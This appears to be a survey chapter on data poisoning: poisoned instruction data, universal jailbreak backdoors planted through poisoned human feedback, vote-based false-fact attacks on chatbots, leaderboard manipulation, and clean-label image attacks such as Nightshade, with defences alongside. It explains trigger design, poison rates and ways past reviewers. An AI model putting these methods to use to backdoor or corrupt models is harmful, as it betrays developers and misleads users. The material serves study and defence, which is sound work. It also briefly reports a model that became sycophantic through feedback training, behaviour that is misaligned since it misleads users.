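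Test questions with known answers are a poor way to find backdoors. A worker who answers honestly unless a certain phrase appears will pass every test question that doesn't contain the phrase. The developer could write test questions about likely targets, such as politicians and brands, but cannot cover every possible trigger. Many comparisons of chatbot answers also have no clearly correct result to test against.

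The test questions must stay secret, but workers on the same project can discuss them, and a vendor that knows the answers can share them. The developer is safer writing the questions itself and sending them through the vendor as ordinary work.

### Poisoned examples in instruction data

The following experiments omit these checks and test what poison does once it is in the dataset. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained models on collections of tasks with instructions and answers. They considered poisoning by members of the public who submit examples, but a contractor who writes examples would have the same opportunity.

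The researchers used ten datasets with about 500 examples each, five for classifying opinions as positive or negative and five for detecting abusive text. Their poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned a chosen name and were labelled positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks the model had not trained on. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, a model with 3 billion weights classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not change. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, the model classified 55.6% of the texts as positive.

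In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared, and the result depended heavily on how many training tasks they poisoned. With 756 poisoned examples in two training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by more than 40 points. This suggests that a worker on a single project would have trouble causing general failure, while a vendor that supplies dozens of projects would find it much easier.

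Wan and colleagues' warning that larger models were easier to poison held only in their first experiment. In the second, their largest model was the least affected. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attack on newer models and also found no steady relationship between model size and vulnerability.

### Corrupting the reward model and changing the final model

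*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is a paid annotator. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a secret trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The goal is a model that refuses harmful requests from everyone except people who know the trigger.

The poison has to survive two stages of training. First, the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model to score answers the way people would. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

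The researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, using models with 7 and 13 billion weights. For the smaller reward model, the results were:

| Poisoned comparisons | Reward model prefers the safer answer, no trigger | Reward model prefers the safer answer, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 210) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0% | 30.4% |
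| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

At 0.5%, the reward model already scored the more harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it worked as well as before.

The final language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 requests, the backdoor clearly appeared only at a poison rate of 5%, or about 2,100 comparisons, which is ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. The attacker can't directly control the second stage of training, because the reward model rates the new answers. More poison helps at that stage by making the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and by adding more requests that contain the trigger.

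Poisoning 3% of the data instead of 5% was enough when the attacker targeted only requests about murder. It was also enough when the second stage ran twice, though the backdoor was weaker. On a project with 300 equally productive workers, an attacker would need 15 accomplices to poison 5% of the data and nine to poison 3%. The researchers thought 5% might be impractical. That seems right if the accomplices are individuals who sign up one by one, but not if the attacker has compromised a vendor.

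They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same person wrote each request and compared the answers, as with Anthropic's data. They mention that a developer could give these two jobs to different people, but did not test this. It looks like a strong defence. If 10% of workers collude and the developer assigns the comparisons at random, 90% of the requests with the trigger go to honest workers, who prefer the safer answer. The reward model would then mostly learn that the trigger makes no difference. As with voting, this defence fails if a dishonest vendor decides who gets which request.

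### How much 22 models differ

Fu and colleagues poisoned preference data for 22 models. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

In one test, researchers rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of the comparisons to mention one of four targets, each a company, a politician or a political topic, and added a trigger to the question. This is closer to the work of a contractor who writes answers than of one who only rates them. With the trigger, one model mentioned the targets an average of 82 percentage points more often than an unpoisoned model did, while the increase for another model was less than one point. The increase also varied by target. Llama-3-8b mentioned the politician 86 points more often but a carmaker only 6 points more often.

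That trigger was an ordinary question. When the researchers replaced it with an out-of-place phrase, the increase for the carmaker went from 6 points to over 90. Strange triggers may therefore work better, but they are also easier for a reviewer to notice.

The other test combined dishonest ratings with the same trigger. In 5% of the comparisons, the researchers added the trigger to the question and swapped the better and worse answers. They chose pairs of similar overall quality to make the swaps less obvious. When the trigger was present, the models' helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automatic scorer's scale, while their honesty fell by no more than 12.

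Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model dramatically, because the logarithm of the attack's effect rises in a straight line with the poison rate. Their own formula suggests otherwise. For Llama-3-8b and the carmaker, it is

log(frequency of mentions) = 143.37 × *ε* − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. But at a poison rate of 0.1%, the frequency would rise only from about 0.06% to 0.07% of answers. The effect gets large at a few per cent, and below that it is slight. (The fit is rough. For the same model and the politician, it predicts a frequency above 100% at a poison rate of 3%.)

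In a separate test on one model, the researchers also tried a version of DPO designed to cope with mislabelled comparisons. It reduced the attack's average effect only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. This version was built for random errors, but a colluding group's errors all favour the same kind of response.

### Newer attacks and defences

*SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment with DPO that planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, a tenth of the share that Rando and Tramèr needed. It also cites an attack that manipulated reward models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, chosen for their effect. *GREAT* (2025) gives poisoning rates of 1–5% for earlier preference attacks. These figures vary because the attacks have different goals and select examples differently, so developers can't rely on any of them as a safe limit.

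A high poison rate doesn't guarantee success either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the comparisons favoured answers that criticised AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to rank those answers higher, but this carried over only partly to their replies to new questions. This may be because DPO teaches a model which of two answers is better without directly teaching it to write the better one. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap between the reward model and the final model.

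*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the smallest set of flips that would push a model towards a chosen behaviour. Later that year, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposed a defence that starts from the same idea. In the simplified models it analyses, flipping a comparison changes a training step by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. The developer can therefore calculate this amount in advance, without knowing which labels are false. If the developer expects at most *K* flips, the defence removes the *K* comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped. Another version keeps them but gives them less weight.

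The drawback of removing the comparisons with the most impact is that they may also be the most informative. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 have an impact of 1 and the rest 0.2, and an attacker can flip 100. With no defence, the attacker can shift the average training step by at most 100 × 1 / 10,000, or 0.01. Removing the top 100 reduces this to 100 × 0.2 / 9,900, or about 0.002. But losing honest data also shifts the average step, and the paper's general formula guarantees only that this shift is at most 0.012. The combined limit is 0.014, which is worse than the limit of 0.01 with no defence.

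This is true for any set of impacts, because the limit on the second shift is at least as large as the attack the defence prevents. The actual loss from removing good data may be far smaller than the limit, so the defence can still help in practice. Yang and colleagues say it helps most when the attacker concentrates on high-impact comparisons.

### Thefts from labelling firms

In April 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) traces it to LiteLLM, widely used open-source software that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group had hidden code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. According to unconfirmed reports, some customers' datasets might have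 been exposed.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The altered version of LiteLLM that the article calls "poisoned" was malicious software, not data poisoning. Neither report mentions any change to training data.

Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports an earlier dispute that was also about secrets. In September 2025, the labelling company Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, alleging that the executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents.

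Theft can still help an attacker poison data later. Stolen project files might contain the answers to hidden test questions or the criteria that reviewers use. An intruder with stolen keys might be able to change labels before delivery, which no panel of workers would notice.

It is unclear how hard it would be to get poison into a dataset through contractors. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who ran the experiment behind the figure of 250 documents, call the feasibility of infiltrating contractors less well studied. Wan, Rando, Fu and their colleagues put the poison into the data themselves, and none measured how much would get past a vendor's reviewers. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion probability of 0.13% for web comments. A similar estimate for contractors' work would require a vendor to let researchers submit bad labels and count how many reached the client.

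## Turning user feedback against the model

Some companies also train models on users' ratings of chatbot answers and reports of spam email. Labelling firms interview their workers and sign contracts with them, but anyone with an account can submit these ratings and reports. Spammers have tried to exploit this on a large scale, but the evidence of deliberate attacks on language models comes from experiments.

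### How a vote becomes training data

A company might run a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, store each vote with the question and answer, and train the model on the votes every few weeks. This training makes answers like the upvoted ones more likely and those like the downvoted ones less likely. Users then vote on the updated model's answers, and those votes go into the next update. Spam filters can learn from reports in the same way, and recommendation systems from clicks. Each user supplies a very small share of the training data, and there are usually no test questions to catch dishonest users.

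Even honest votes can make a commercial model worse. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made one of its models sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, *LLM Hypnosis*, 2025). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots in public use, suggests one reason. People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on the votes can learn to flatter. People also tend not to vote when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, so training on the votes favours long answers over questions.

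### Spam reports and one-star reviews

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein of Google described two ways to abuse feedback, both of which Google had seen in practice. In feedback weaponisation, attackers use reports or ratings to get legitimate content punished, such as a competitor's. In model skewing, they use false feedback to shift the line that a classifier draws between good and bad. The term "feedback weaponisation" can also be used more broadly to cover both.

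Gmail's spam filter is the clearest real case of model skewing. Some of the most advanced spammer groups, which had an obvious financial motive, regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping to teach the filter to let similar messages through. Bursztein, who reported the attacks first-hand from Google, counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt let more spam through.

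In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan turned feedback against legitimate content by leaving thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. This probably wasn't data poisoning, because one-star ratings lower an average without any model having to learn from them. False reports would be data poisoning if, for example, a social network trained its moderation software on them and the software learned to treat a rival's ordinary posts as abuse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in a test that this kind of harm is possible by poisoning the SpamBayes filter's training mail so that the filter kept chosen legitimate messages from reaching their recipients.

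Bursztein advises companies not to punish anyone on the basis of feedback alone, even when the feedback is suspiciously good, because attackers have bought fake likes for innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished.

### What Tay learned

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologised and blamed trolls who had attacked the service. Cinà and colleagues are among many who cite Tay as a real case of data poisoning, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users.

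Tay would repeat phrases on request, so users could make it post almost anything without changing the model. But Microsoft's statement, quoted by Ingram (2016) in Fortune, suggested that Tay was learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A press report in the AI Incident Database also noted offensive replies that nobody had asked Tay to repeat.

Those replies could have come from data Microsoft collected before the launch. *TayAndYou*, a blog post about the incident, found that many of the replies that drew the most attention were near copies of older messages. It concluded that Tay may not have learned anything from its conversations. That is also partly a guess, because Microsoft had not published details of the model. Tay's users poisoned it only if it updated itself on their messages. If it was repeating their words or reproducing old tweets, the lesson is about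 missing output filters and careless data collection.

### Planting a false fact with votes

Hilel and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could train a language model to repeat a false statement to other users. Their attacker can only type messages and vote on the replies. This attack is harder than poisoning data as a contractor, because the model has to produce the false statement before the attacker can upvote it.

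The attacker gets around this by giving the model a true and a false sentence and asking it to choose one at random. Whenever the model picks the false one, the attacker gives it a thumbs up. The company's records then contain a false statement that the model produced and a user approved.

The random choice matters because of how the training works. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single votes instead of comparisons between two answers. For an upvoted answer, it tries to increase

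log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

If the attacker ordered the model to state the falsehood, the probability of that answer would already be close to 100%, so the vote could hardly raise it and would teach the model almost nothing. With a random choice, the probability starts at about 50% and can double. The attacker can also add the question that ordinary users would ask, to help the model repeat the falsehood in other conversations.

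The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary votes. They tried to plant facts about invented things (such as a jungle animal), false financial news, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check. They then counted how often the model gave a false or insecure answer a higher probability than a good one.

| What the attacker planted | Poisoned votes | All votes | Bad answer preferred without poison | Bad answer preferred with poison |
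|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The result for the invented facts was 51% without the added question and 97% when the researchers wrote the poisoned answers themselves. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60% throughout.

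In the two rows on financial news, adding five times as many ordinary votes cut the poisoned share of votes from 33% to 9%, but the attack still worked most of the time. That suggests a popular chatbot can't rely on its honest users' votes to stop an attack, although nobody has tested this with the number of votes a large company collects.

Some of the paper's claims go beyond its results. Hilel and colleagues say that a few hundred votes are enough to make a model write insecure code, but that experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the training data. Getting a model to choose a false statement over one alternative is also easier than getting it to produce that statement unprompted in conversation. The paper simulated "ordinary users" with a dataset on which the model had already trained, so their votes had little effect on it, and none of those votes contradicted the attacker. On a real service,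 some users would probably downvote a false report about a well-known company, though few would have a view on an imaginary animal.

The researchers did not attack a live chatbot, and they acknowledge that companies may already filter out votes like these. They informed the major providers. Dishonest feedback can do harm even without retraining. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that false scores can make a system less safe when a language model uses them to rewrite the system's instructions.

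### Retraining on the pictures that users pick

Some companies let users of their image generators pick from several versions of a picture, then train the next model on the picks. If everyone chooses honestly, the models gradually produce more of what people like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) examines what happens if a rival company pays people to choose badly.

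Suppose half of a model's pictures are good, the rest are bad, and each user chooses from a large batch. An honest user is three times as likely to pick any given good picture as any given bad one, so 75% of honest picks are good. Malicious users always pick bad ones. If 20% of users are malicious, good pictures make up 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, of all picks. If the next model reproduces that mixture and the process repeats, the share of good picks rises to about 65% and eventually settles at 70%. Without malicious users, it would approach 100%. If a third of users are malicious, it stays at 50%.

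Wei and Zhang give a general condition. They score each picture by its appeal to honest users, so that a picture with twice the score is twice as likely to be picked, and score its appeal to malicious users in the same way. For a large batch, their result comes to

new average = old average + (1 − *φ*) × *V* / *A* + *φ* × *C* / *B*

The averages are of the honest scores. *φ* is the share of malicious users, *V* is the variance of the honest scores (how much they differ between pictures), and *A* is the old average of the honest scores. *B* is the average malicious score. *C* is the covariance of the honest and malicious scores, which is positive if malicious users tend to like the same pictures as honest users and negative if they tend to like the pictures honest users dislike.

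*V* is never negative, so honest choices always help or make no difference. If *C* is zero or positive, the average cannot fall, and the model still moves towards what honest users want. If *C* is negative, the model may stop short of the best result or decline, though the example with 20% malicious users shows that it does not always get worse.

The researchers also ran experiments with the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of object. They assumed that users ranked these kinds, with aeroplanes first. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and the next model trained on a selection of 25,000. The researchers falsified 20% of the comparisons that guided the selection. When they chose the comparisons that would do the most damage, the model ended up mostly producing the least popular kinds. When they chose comparisons at random, the results varied between runs, and the model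 still produced a fair number of the favourites. The pictures looked about as good as before, so a check on image quality alone would have missed the attack.

Mixing in real photographs is a common way to stabilise models that train on their own output. Here it moved the generated pictures back towards the mixture in the original dataset, but not towards what users wanted. The preferences in these experiments came from a formula, and the attacker needed good data on honest users' tastes. There is no known case of a company sabotaging a rival in this way.

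### The price of a fake crowd

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further example from the same user. A limit forces the attacker to use more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Leaving out a one-off cost that is specific to the website, it is

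cost = (*N* / *m*, rounded up) × price of an account + *N* × cost of a vote

where *N* is the number of votes and *m* is the most that one account can cast.

Suppose an attacker wants 200 votes to count in full and faces hypothetical prices of $1 for a new account and one cent for each vote. The company could use trust weighting, such as counting votes from new accounts at a tenth of their value. The attacker might then pay $5 each for older accounts, whose votes count in full.

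| Company's rule | Accounts | Votes | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 200 | $3 |
| 5 votes per account | 40 | 200 | $42 |
| 5 votes per account, new accounts count a tenth; attacker uses new accounts | 400 | 2,000 | $420 |
| The same rule; attacker buys older accounts | 40 | 200 | $202 |

The two rules together make the attack about 67 times as expensive, because a sensible attacker would buy the older accounts. But $202 would not deter someone who hopes to profit from false financial news. The need for 40 accounts is probably a bigger obstacle, since the company may notice that they all praise the same unusual claim. The rules also reduce the influence of honest newcomers and frequent voters.

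Attackers' accounts are hard to detect from their votes. The leaderboard researchers simulated a test that flags accounts whose votes would be very unlikely to come from an ordinary user. When the model they wanted to promote or demote was absent, the test caught attackers who voted at random but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking exposed the second group too, but made the leaderboard less useful. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

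An attacker on an ordinary chatbot could similarly hide each false vote among four honest ones. With a limit of five votes per account, that would take 200 older accounts instead of 40 and cost $1,010, so the limit and the test work better together.

### Delays, outliers and reference sets

Waiting before retraining gives a company time to find fake accounts and delete their votes, and it dilutes a sudden burst of false votes. If a chatbot gets 2,000 votes a day, 200 false votes are 10% of one day's total but only about 0.1% of three months' total. The experiment with financial news is a reason not to rely on dilution alone, and a patient attacker could spread the votes over the whole period. A chatbot's developer can usually wait a few months, but a spam filter has to adapt to new spam much sooner.

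Removing outliers means discarding votes or voters that differ too much from the rest. Suppose a service has 10,000 voters, of whom 20 are attackers and 500 are honest people with unusual preferences, such as speakers of a regional dialect who like answers in that dialect. If the company drops the 500 most unusual voters and catches every attacker, it also drops 480 honest people. The next model will serve dialect speakers worse, and they may downvote it even more.

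Wei and Zhang warn that the filter might remove feedback from honest minorities. It might also miss the attackers, because Wei and Zhang designed their attack to stay close to normal preferences. It would be safer to look for signs of coordination, such as accounts created on the same day that vote on the same claim within minutes of each other. Even that could catch an honest group that organised to report a real fault.

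A fixed reference set, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, contains test cases that a new model must get right before release. For a spam filter, it would include known spam and legitimate mail. A filter that had learned from false reports to accept the spam would fail the test. The set is less likely to catch a narrow falsehood. In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, for example, knowledge scores hardly changed. If the set reflects only the majority's preferences, it can also block changes that a minority would welcome.

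Bursztein also suggests running the old and new models on the same traffic and comparing the results before release. This could reveal a new tendency to write insecure code, because people often ask for code. The comparison would probably miss a false claim about an obscure subject, although few people would encounter it.

A company can also rely less on votes. *CharacterFlywheel* found that biases in honest feedback made a model of users' thumbs-up votes unsuitable for direct training, and uses the model only as an extra score to rank the chatbot's candidate answers. To rank highly, a false answer with many votes would then also need good scores on the other measures, but honest users' votes also count for less.

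## Poisoned examples that look correct

BadNets, the experiment with stickers on stop signs, used false labels, so a reviewer who compared every image with its label could have caught the poison. Fendley and colleagues define clean-label poisoning, by contrast, as an attack in which a person would agree with the label on every example the attacker has modified. The attacker uses perturbation injection, making changes too small to cast doubt on the label.

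*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that checks pictures of luggage. An attacker who wants it to pass one particular bag slightly alters a small fraction of the training images. People look at all the images and label them correctly. The trained system does well in tests and makes a mistake only when that bag comes through.

The attacker never alters the picture of the bag itself. This distinguishes poisoning from an adversarial example, which is an input modified to fool a finished model. Fowl (2022) notes in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* that researchers generally consider poisoning harder, because the attacker does not know how the victim will train the model or what weights will result.

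### A problem inside a problem

Suppose there are *N* training images and the attacker can change *P* of them, so the poison rate is *P*/*N*. Write *xᵢ* for an image, *yᵢ* for its correct label and Δ*ᵢ* for the attacker's change to it. The loss *L* measures how wrong a model with weights *θ* is about an image. The attacker wants the model to give a target image *x*ₜ the false label *y*′, and so looks for the changes Δ that minimise

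*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*′; *θ*(Δ))

where *θ*(Δ) stands for the weights that minimise

(1/*N*) × sum over all *i* of *L*(*xᵢ* + Δ*ᵢ*, *yᵢ*; *θ*)

No pixel may change by more than a limit *m*, and Δ*ᵢ* is zero for every image outside the attacker's *P*.

The victim picks the weights that best fit the training set, so the attacker looks for changes to the training set that will make those weights produce the wrong output for the target. The attacker has to retrain the model to know exactly whether a change helps. Biggio and colleagues could solve a problem of this kind for a support vector machine with 100 images, but doing so is infeasible for a large neural network.

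*MetaPoison* (2020) made it manageable by simulating only a few steps of the victim's training. This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. The attack was still slow. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and that poisoning ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 days on one GPU.

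### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had earlier found a way to avoid the inner problem altogether. Their method works with features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture just before it decides on a label. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture *b* and looks for the picture *x* that minimises

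‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β* × ‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f* gives a picture's features, *t* is the target, and the double bars denote distance. The first term pulls the new picture's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to *b*, and *β* sets the balance between the two.

If *b* is a frog and *t* is an aeroplane, the result looks like a frog to a person, who labels it as one, but the network represents it much like that aeroplane. A network that learns to classify the poisoned picture as a frog is therefore likely to classify the aeroplane as a frog.

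This works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a finished network and trains only its last layer on new images. Shafahi and colleagues trained such a network on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image, about 0.06% of the total. They repeated the test with 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The researchers warn that a 100% success rate is not typical. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

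A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained the whole network. The early layers adjusted until the altered frog had a frog's features again, while the aeroplane's features stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images and overlaid a copy of the target on each at 30% opacity. This raised the success rate to about 60% for passing off a bird as a dog. The images were only 32 pixels wide, which helped hide the overlay, but a reviewer who saw all 50 together might notice the same faint bird in each.

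The attacker in these tests also knew the victim's network and its weights. Zhu (2019) pointed out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that every earlier clean-label attack had assumed this, and set out to poison networks the attacker did not know.

### Gradient matching

An example's gradient determines how training adjusts the weights in response to it. If the attacker could simply add the picture of the bag with the label "safe", its gradient would push the weights towards the desired mistake. Geiping and colleagues instead alter other, correctly labelled pictures so that their gradients push in the same direction. They minimise

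1 − cos(angle between *g*ₜ and *g*ₚ)

where *g*ₜ is the gradient for the target with its false label and *g*ₚ is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. For a model with just two weights, *g*ₜ might be (3, 4). If *g*ₚ is (6, 8), it points the same way and the result is 0, the best possible. If *g*ₚ is (4, −3), it is at a right angle and the result is 1. Only the direction counts, because the size of a gradient varies greatly during training.

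The attacker needs one trained model, which can be public, and adjusts the pixels to lower the result. Poisoning ImageNet this way took less than four hours on one GPU.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two directions stay close enough and the training steps are small enough, the victim's ordinary training also reduces the attacker's loss. The match may not last, because the attacker matches the gradients for one set of weights and the victim's weights keep changing. In the run they show, it held well enough that the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it turned negative in training on clean data.

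The main results, all for an 18-layer network trained from scratch, are:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Largest pixel change, out of 255 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% (500) | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, standard benchmark | 1% (500) | 8 | 45% |
| ImageNet | 0.05% (over 500) | 8 | 80% |

Feature collision succeeded only about 1% of the time under the conditions in the first row. The ImageNet figure represents eight successes in ten attempts, each with a different target image and one trained model.

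The attack is narrow. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its success rate fell from 90% with one target to 65% per target with two and 36% per target with four. The main tests also use a fixed target image, whereas a luggage scanner would capture the bag from a slightly different angle each time.

### When the victim crops the images or uses another model

These delicate changes can survive real training if the attacker prepares for it, despite the usual objection that the developer will resize and crop the images in ways the attacker does not know in detail. Many developers use augmentation, which means shifting and mirroring the images at random during training to make the data more varied. On CIFAR-10, this cut Geiping and colleagues' success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91% when they also shifted and mirrored the images at random while preparing the poison. They had to know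 the kind of augmentation but did not need to know the victim's random choices.

An unfamiliar network is a bigger obstacle. On the benchmark, poison prepared with one type of network succeeded 45% of the time on that type, 36% on a similar type and 8% on a very different one. Preparing the poison on all three types at once raised the rates to 49%, 38% and 35%. An attacker who can guess a shortlist of likely networks therefore loses little by not knowing which one the victim will choose.

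The attack also worked when the victim trained on only some of the poisoned data. When the researchers randomly removed half of the ImageNet training data, both clean and poisoned, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five.

The most realistic test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images without revealing how. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with pixel changes of up to 32 and used the service to train five models. The false label was among the top five predictions of all five models, but it was the top prediction of only one. They call the attack "measurably effective", which is fair, but one in five is a much lower success rate than they achieved on their own machines.

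The objection is therefore wrong about augmentation and half right about unknown training details. The tests provide less evidence about resizing. Shifting and mirroring an image is mild compared with the shrinking and recompression that websites often apply, as the changed files in CC-3M suggest. An attacker who controls the final file, such as a contractor or an intruder in a storage account, does not have this problem.

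### Nightshade

All of these attacks on classifiers took place in experiments, but artists use a form of clean-label poisoning in practice, against companies that train image generators on their work without permission. A crawler's owner can ignore a website's request not to be crawled, so *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes poisoned pictures as a stronger deterrent.

The attack works because a model learns each concept from relatively few pictures. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, has 600 million captioned images, but more than 92% of the nouns in its captions appear with fewer than 240,000 images each. To corrupt what a model learns about the word "dog", an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

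Nightshade resembles feature collision, but targets a concept instead of a single image. It takes an accurately captioned photograph of a dog and an AI-generated picture of a cat, then alters the photograph so that its features move towards the cat's, while limiting how visible the change is. A model trained on enough of these photographs starts to draw cats when asked for a dog.

Shan and colleagues tested this mainly by continuing to train three existing image generators on 100,000 new images. With 50 poisoned images for a concept, 70–80% of the pictures they generated for it failed to show it, and with 200, over 84% failed. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time. It took 750 to 1,000 ordinary pictures with false captions to produce a similar effect.

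The small numbers partly reflect the small amount of new data. When the researchers trained a model from scratch on a million images, the number of poisoned images had to equal about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. The large generators had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images. If the 2% held at that scale, an attack on a model trained from scratch would need nearly 20,000 poisoned images per concept. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, but it suggests that artists have a better chance of affecting an update than a full training run.

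Poisoning "dog" also spoils related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so a user can't avoid the damage by rewording the request. Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 concepts, with 100 images each, ruined a generator's output in general. Those 25,000 poisoned images, alongside 100,000 clean ones, made up 20% of the data, about the share the researchers cite for older attacks meant to make a model fail overall. This result is therefore weaker evidence of efficiency than the results for single concepts.

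Nightshade also works when the attacker doesn't know the target model. In tests, 200 images prepared with one generator had an attack success rate of between 72% and 90% against a different one.

The same technique has since been applied to models that describe pictures. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called Shadowcast that makes a model write about one concept when shown a picture of another.

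### Detecting and stripping the changes

Because Nightshade's captions are accurate, some common ways of cleaning data have little effect on it. Shan and colleagues tried a filter that removes images that do not match their captions. It caught 89% of the falsely captioned images but only 47% of Nightshade's. Having a model write new captions did not help much either, since the new captions mostly mentioned the same concepts.

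*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) does much better because it trains a detector to find Nightshade's own traces. Anyone can make the training examples by downloading Nightshade, running it on clean pictures and comparing the results with the originals. In the paper's test, the detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms. *LightShed* can also estimate the added pattern and remove it, making the picture usable for training again.

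Shan and colleagues had anticipated detection and argued that even a perfect detector would help artists, since a company that discarded every Nightshade image would be doing what the artists wanted. The argument doesn't hold if the company cleans the images and uses them. Cleaning takes computing power, but a company could clean only the images the detector flags.

Removing the protection from images may now take even less effort. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models, given a short instruction to remove noise, defeated all six protection schemes tested. On Mist, which protects an artist's style, this method worked better than LightShed. Nightshade was not tested, but it relies on the same kind of slight change to the pixels, so it is probably vulnerable too.

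The companies also gain an advantage over time. An artist protects a picture once, before posting it, and cannot update the copies that others have saved, so whoever collects those copies can wait for better removal tools. Pleimling and colleagues found that more capable editing models removed more of the protection, and they failed to design changes that would resist the models.

According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool from many of the same researchers, almost nine million times by June 2025. The figure shows how much artists want such protection, but not how many altered pictures ended up in training sets or whether they changed any commercial model.

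### Text that never mentions its subject

An attacker can change a pixel by 3% without anyone noticing, but poisoning text requires replacing whole words, which readers can see. The attacker can still hide what the poison is about.

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to make a classifier label any review containing a film's title as positive. The direct method is to add negative sentences about the film to the training data with positive labels, but a developer who noticed the problem could search for the title and delete them. The researchers started from those sentences and replaced one word at a time until none of the title's words remained. They chose each new word by simulating one step of the victim model's training and estimating which word would best preserve the attack.

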